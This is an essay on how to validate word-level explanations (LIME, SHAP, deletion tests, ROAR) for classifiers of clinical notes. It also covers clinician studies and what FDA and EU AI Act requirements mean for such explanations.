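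Topics are a looser way to group words. Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020), in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*, propose combining LIME with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. They expect altering a text by topic to give more realistic samples and more reproducible explanations, but they did not measure its effect. The topic model they suggest ignores word order, so it could put "fever", "sepsis" and "antibiotics" in one group about infection and leave out "No". Removing that topic from the invented note would produce "No. Plan ureteral stent", which is still unrealistic.

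Pham and colleagues also suggest that substitutes may work better for phrases than for single words, since removing a longer stretch has a larger effect on the prediction. That seems plausible for notes, because it is harder to guess "No sepsis" from the words around it than to guess "No" from "sepsis". But a language model filling the longer gap has even more freedom to invent a finding, so I would leave the phrase out in a first attempt.

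### Asking a language model for the scores

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o could replace the explainer. The classifier judged whether a published medical study used rigorous methods, so its inputs were records from the research literature, not patient notes. The researchers chose 200 records, deliberately including many on which the classifier was unsure.

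GPT-4o first received the classifier's output with each token masked on its own. It then had ten rounds to choose 10 to 30 further combinations of tokens to mask, and could see all earlier results. Finally, it scored each token. One version of the prompt included the tokens and the criteria for rigorous research, while the other gave only the tokens' positions.

The researchers compared the scores with those from SHAP's partition explainer and from integrated gradients. They masked the tokens in order of importance and averaged the change in the predicted probability, counting changes in the expected direction as positive.

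| Explainer | Average change | Correlation with SHAP's scores |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (partition) | 0.222 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | −0.031 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.004 |

GPT-4o's scores were close to useless. When the researchers masked the tokens it had marked as evidence against rigour, the prediction moved in the wrong direction on average. GPT-4o also scored the word "pilot" as evidence for rigour, contrary to the criteria and to both other methods.

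A lack of information can't explain GPT-4o's low score. A record had about 400 tokens, so GPT-4o received about 400 single-token results plus 100 to 300 more, whereas the partition explainer needed only 86 runs for a text of 512 tokens. GPT-4o could have scored well above zero by copying out the single-token results, which are ordinary leave-one-out scores. It failed to convert one long list of numbers into another, which a few lines of code can do reliably. Fitting LIME's linear model to the same masked texts would have been a useful control.

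That version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024, and current models are far more capable, so they may not fail in the same way. Even with a better model, the text would still be unrealistic under this design, because the classifier would receive the same masks. The test cost about $1 per record, and a discharge summary of several thousand tokens would cost more. The version that received only positions did about as well as the other, so a hospital could at least run such a test without sending a patient's words to an outside company.

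*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* suggests a more promising approach, in which the language model groups the tokens and SHAP computes the scores. In a clinical note, the language model would mark "No sepsis" and "ureteral stent" as units, and ordinary software would remove them and calculate the scores. A clinician could check the grouping before seeing any scores.

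## When is such an explanation valid enough for medical use?

Removing whole findings would make the altered notes more realistic, but a hospital would still need to check the scores before showing them to a doctor. Nobody knows the true scores for a neural network that reads discharge summaries, so researchers rely on indirect checks, any one of which a misleading explanation can pass. They delete the top-ranked words and see how the prediction changes, compare those words with the ones an expert would highlight, or ask clinicians whether the explanation helps.

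### Deletion tests can share the explainer's error

To turn a deletion test into a single score, researchers average the fall in the model's output after each removal. They call this the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of [f(x) − f(x without its i top-ranked words)]

Here f(x) is the output for the intact note and N is the number of words. A higher value is supposed to mean a more faithful ranking.

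After a few deletions, the model receives the same kind of broken note that LIME and SHAP use. If it behaves oddly on such notes, the explanation and the deletion test can contain the same error. For example, suppose a note has 20 distinct words, and an imaginary classifier's output, 1 or 0, depends on whether "stent" is present when at most two words are missing, and on whether "and" is present when more are missing. A ranking with "stent" first and "and" last gets an AOPC (the average drop in output as words are deleted in ranked order) of only 0.15, because the output returns to 1 at the third deletion and stays there until "and" is deleted. A ranking with "and" first and "stent" last gets 0.90, so the test strongly favours the ranking that is wrong about the real note.

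Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a model's accuracy can fall just because its input is damaged. Their classifier labelled 76.68 percent of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent after they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average colour. A new model trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task.

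They also made artificial data in which only four of 16 numbers were informative, and removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, the model's accuracy still fell quickly, which made a completely wrong ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the informative numbers. The deletion curves for the kidney-stone classifier were made without retraining, so they may be misleading in the same way.

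### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They score the features of every training and test example, remove the top-ranked share from each, train a new model from scratch and measure its accuracy. They repeat this for several shares, with five training runs each. Removing the features that a good method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing features at random. On three collections of photographs, three common gradient-based methods did no better than random.

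ROAR has trouble with duplicate information. If "ureteral" and "stent" always occur together and an explainer credits only "stent", the retrained model performs just as well without "stent" because it can use "ureteral" instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore compute new importance scores with the retrained model after each round of masking. "Ureteral" should then score highest and be masked next.

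Two of the eight datasets, Diabetes and Anemia, consist of long hospital texts from MIMIC. The table gives faithfulness scores for an LSTM, an older type of network, and for RoBERTa, which received only the first 512 tokens. A score of 0 means the explanation did no better than masking random words, and a score of 100 would mean that accuracy fell at once to its level on fully masked text.

| Attribution method | Diabetes, LSTM | Diabetes, RoBERTa | Anemia, LSTM | Anemia, RoBERTa |
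|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 66.5 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Gradient | 57.4 | 57.9 | 1.0 | 18.2 |
| Input times gradient | 33.7 | 53.4 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.4 | 26.1 | 4.9 | 12.5 |

Some of these estimates are very uncertain, especially for RoBERTa. Still, the gradient method did well on one clinical task but performed close to chance on another, even though both models used the same LSTM design. A hospital that validated an explainer for its mortality model can't assume it also works for its length-of-stay model.

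Madsen and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, and they consider the procedure infeasible for SHAP because it requires an explanation of every text in the dataset. Testing LIME this way would take more than a billion runs of the classifier, given 467 summaries, 50,000 altered copies of each, ten levels of masking and five training runs.

The procedure also trains a new model in each round, so it evaluates a type of model, while a hospital wants to know about the specific model it has installed. It can also leak the correct outcome to the retrained model. Suppose the explainer scores words as evidence for the correct outcome, so that "sepsis" is removed from the notes of patients who stayed long but remains in the others. The retrained model can then learn that a note containing "sepsis" means a short stay. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make a faithful explanation look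 worse than it is, but never better.

More fundamentally, a ranking can do well in ROAR without containing any information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with an example where the features are two independent coin flips and the correct label is the first flip. One explainer ranks either flip first, depending on the model, while another always ranks the first flip first. The second explainer gets the better ROAR score because ROAR then always removes the useful feature. Similarly, a list of words that generally go with long hospital stays could score well even if nobody had run the classifier.

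Song and colleagues found a related effect in images. Blurring a finished score map can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and 76 of 81 with another. They did not test text, where the equivalent would be spreading each word's score over its neighbours.

A hospital that can train its own classifier has a better option. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trains the classifier on masked texts from the start, so the test needs no retraining. The software masks the top-ranked tokens in steps, computes new scores after each step, and compares the loss of performance with that from random masking. It also checks that the masked text still resembles the model's training inputs, which would flag altered notes that are too strange to trust. The test uses the same model the hospital would use.

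### A deletion score has no fixed scale

Suppose LIME gets an AOPC of 0.25 on a hospital's classifier. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that this may be nearly perfect or quite poor, depending on the classifier. They compare two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

f₁ and f₂ both return 1, and the exact scores are their coefficients. Removing the inputs of f₁ one at a time, largest coefficient first, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂ the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second gets a higher average because f₂ relies mostly on one input. The highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve was around 0.3 for one real language model and 0.8 for another.

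Edin and colleagues therefore rescale the result:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every order of deletion, which is feasible only for about a dozen words. An approximation keeps only a few promising orders at each step. It took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor, and a 1,024-token summary would need four times as many model runs. On a collection of news texts, the search had to keep 1,000 orders instead of five to give stable results. None of the test datasets was clinical.

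Normalising changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of explanation methods within one model. A hospital choosing between LIME and SHAP for a single classifier can probably skip normalising. It matters when comparing classifiers, including the same classifier before and after training on masked notes. Edin and colleagues list the experiments by Hase and colleagues among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may mislead for this reason.

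Rescaling doesn't remove the error that broken notes cause. For the classifier that switches from "stent" to "and", the limits used for rescaling are 0.05 and 1. After rescaling, the wrong ranking still scores 0.89, and the ranking with "stent" first and "and" last scores 0.11.

### Why the tests disagree

Even when a model behaves well on altered notes, two tests of an explanation can give opposite results. Suppose a classifier predicts a long stay if it finds either "fever" or "antibiotics" in a note that contains both, and the explanation lists only "fever". Keeping only that word preserves the prediction, so the explanation passes a sufficiency test. Deleting it doesn't change the prediction, because "antibiotics" is still there, so the explanation fails a comprehensiveness test. If the classifier requires both words, the explanation fails the sufficiency test and passes the comprehensiveness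 test.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight tests of explanation faithfulness in a common form. Some test whether the scores predict how much the output will change. Others test whether removing the named features lowers the output, or whether keeping only those features preserves it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because a list of scores doesn't define a specific claim about the model. People have to choose that claim based on the purpose of the explanation.

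For example, US lenders must send a notice with their reasons when they refuse credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

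Medical records contain errors, such as an old diagnosis copied into a new note. A doctor who uses an explanation to look for such errors needs to know which single correction would change the prediction most. Leave-one-out scores suit that purpose better than Shapley values, although they miss cases where either of two words alone is enough to support the prediction. A hospital should therefore decide what the explanation is for before it picks a test. Otherwise it can run several tests and report only the one that its explainer passes.

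### Agreement with medical coders

An explanation can be checked against text that experts have highlighted, without altering the notes. The main clinical collection of such highlights is MDACE, which Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) built from MIMIC records. Professional coders assigned billing codes and marked the text that supported each one. One team marked 3,934 pieces of evidence in 302 hospital charts and could stop once it had enough to justify a code. Another team marked all the evidence it could find in 52 charts, a total of 5,563 pieces.

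In each team, two coders first marked three charts independently. Their agreement was modest, at 0.53 in the first team and 0.24 in the second, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the coders discussed their differences and a supervisor settled those that remained, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96. These later figures show that coders can reach a consensus, but they are weak evidence of how similarly the coders would mark a new chart on their own. Many of the early differences were harmless, such as marking the same fact in two different places.

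*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared coders' highlights with explanations from coding models, which were produced by a method that combines attention weights and gradients. The test set had 61 discharge summaries with 586 pieces of evidence. For the better of two models, the explanation included at least one of the coders' words in roughly 80 percent of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. When there was no overlap, the explanation still had the same meaning as the coders' evidence about half the time. Some of the coders' evidence was also flawed. In one note about a former smoker, they marked only "in the distant past".

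These data can show whether an explanation directs a coder to text that supports a code, which is useful, but not whether the model used that text. Beckh and colleagues included codes that the model had failed to predict, so an explanation could score well by finding good evidence for a code that the model rejected. The better model had also been trained on coders' highlights, which rewarded it for attending to the same words. That may have changed how it makes predictions, but we can't tell from its overlap with the highlights.

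Many predictions have no equivalent of the evidence that supports a medical code. The word "hypertension" in a note supports the code for hypertension, but no phrase in an admission note establishes that the patient will die or stay in hospital for nine days. An expert can mark plausible risk factors, but a good model may use others.

Removing stopwords such as "and", "of" and "with" from the list can also easily inflate agreement with experts. Suppose SHAP explains a rise from a baseline of 0.50 to a prediction of 0.80, and stopwords and redaction marks account for 0.12 of the 0.30. If both are filtered out, the doctor sees only sensible medical words, but these account for 60 percent of the rise. Filtering leaves the model unchanged and hides the best clue that something is wrong with it. A short display should at least show the combined score of the hidden words.

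### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang showed their 32 clinicians four kinds of explanation for the predicted risk of death: LIME, highlights based on attention weights, three similar patients from the training data, and reasons written by GPT-4. Each clinician saw one example of each kind, in random order. About 78 percent of the participants were nurses and 9 percent were physicians.

Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and none preferred the attention highlights. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and several were bothered by highlighted words such as "of" and "with". But 14 reported that LIME's words matched their own thinking. Eighteen agreed that the written reasons increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME.

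The favourite explanation had the weakest connection to the model. GPT-4 wrote it from the note and the predicted outcome, giving reasons for and against that outcome. It could have written equally convincing reasons even if the classifier had based its prediction on a template heading.

Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand for anything obviously wrong or irrelevant. That is sensible in a survey about presentation, but the ratings therefore don't show how clinicians would react to LIME's ordinary output. Participants also didn't have to judge whether a prediction was right. The classifier was correct for about 88 percent of test patients, while predicting survival for everyone would have been correct for about 90 percent and missed every death. An explanation that helped clinicians notice this weakness might have been more valuable than one they rated highly.

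### Do explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A group of 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations, and 231 received predictions alone.

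Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline when they saw a sound model's predictions with explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. With explanations added, it still fell by 9.1 points, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports. The explanations therefore did little, if anything, to protect clinicians from the bias.

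This happened even though the explanations exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). So a faithful explanation can fail to help even when it clearly shows that the model is using the wrong evidence.

The explanations in that study marked areas of images, so the result may not apply to notes. A doctor might spot a suspicious template heading in a list of words more easily than a suspicious region of a scan. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with a text classifier that relies on a planted heading, and comparing a faithful word list, a filtered list and no list.

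Other studies found mixed effects. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises one in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual case than with explanations based on typical examples. In another, explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. The paper also describes clinicians who said they distrusted AI advice but followed it anyway, which is a good reason not to rely on surveys of preference. Edin and colleagues note that Kayser and colleagues showed in 2024 that incorrect explanations can persuade physicians to accept an incorrect diagnosis.

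### Would a word heat map satisfy regulators?

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth requires that the software let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations" rather than rely primarily on them. If software fails a criterion, the FDA regulates it as a device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

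A heat map of words alone would not meet the fourth criterion. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An article by the firm Katten in the National Law Review adds patient-specific information and anything known or unknown that the professional should consider. Word scores provide none of the items Frier Levitt lists and only part of what Katten adds.

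An unfaithful heat map could also undermine the purpose of the criterion, because a doctor who reviews "sepsis" and "hypotension" while the model relies on a template heading has not reviewed the basis for the recommendation. Another article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will now consider the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when judging whether independent review is possible. Few doctors could investigate a list of word scores during an emergency.

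The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires more than a heat map from high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that contain AI. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them be able to interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

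Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. The right applies to a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage, but not to medical devices in general. None of these articles requires word scores. A provider could include them in the information it supplies, but would then have to explain what they mean and where they fail.

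### Three claims that a word score might support

Whether an explanation is valid enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Suppose LIME gives "sepsis" a high score in the invented note. A developer could conclude that the model reacts to the string "sepsis", or that it relies on the patient's infection status. A doctor might conclude that the score justifies keeping the patient in hospital. LIME does not collect the evidence needed for the last two conclusions.

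To check the second, the developer could take many real notes and replace "No sepsis" with "Sepsis", with other wordings of the same fact, and with nothing. If the model relies on the finding, its output should change with the meaning and stay about the same across wordings. A clinician should confirm that each edited note is believable and that the edit doesn't contradict the rest of the note.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do LIME or SHAP supply it? |
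|---|---|---|
| The program reacts to this word | Outputs with and without the word, first in the otherwise intact note and then in other contexts | Partly. The score averages reactions over many altered notes, so a direct edit of the intact note should confirm it |
| The model relies on this finding | Consistent changes in output when realistic edits remove, reverse or reword the finding in many notes | No. A high score can suggest which findings to test |
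| The finding justifies the decision | Clinical evidence that acting on the finding benefits such patients, and a check that the finding is true of this patient | No. Even a perfectly faithful score describes only the model |

LIME or SHAP can be valid enough for suggesting possible faults to a developer, who loses only the time spent testing a false lead. At the bedside, a false lead can affect treatment, and the doctor can't test it by editing the text. A hospital shouldn't present the scores to doctors as reasons for a decision.

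### What a study should report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that researchers should publish the assumptions behind an attribution together with the ranking, and proposes a ten-item checklist for doing so. For explanations of clinical notes, a reader needs at least the following:

- The replacement rule, along with the software package, its version and any settings that affect the altered notes. The study should also say whether repeated words disappear together and print a few altered notes in full.
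- The number of altered copies per note and the number of distinct words or tokens that received scores.
- The model's confidence at each share of words removed, from the intact note to the empty one. These figures should come from real notes that the model did not train on, with separate results for each predicted class.
- The results of repeat runs on the same note, including how much each score varied. A stable ranking of tiny scores and an unstable ranking of large ones are different problems, and the overlap between two lists of top words can't distinguish them.
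- A control for note length. Researchers can compare deletion with masking, which keeps the length constant, and remove equal amounts of text that should be irrelevant, such as hospital contact details. If the prediction changes just as much, the scores may reflect length more than content.
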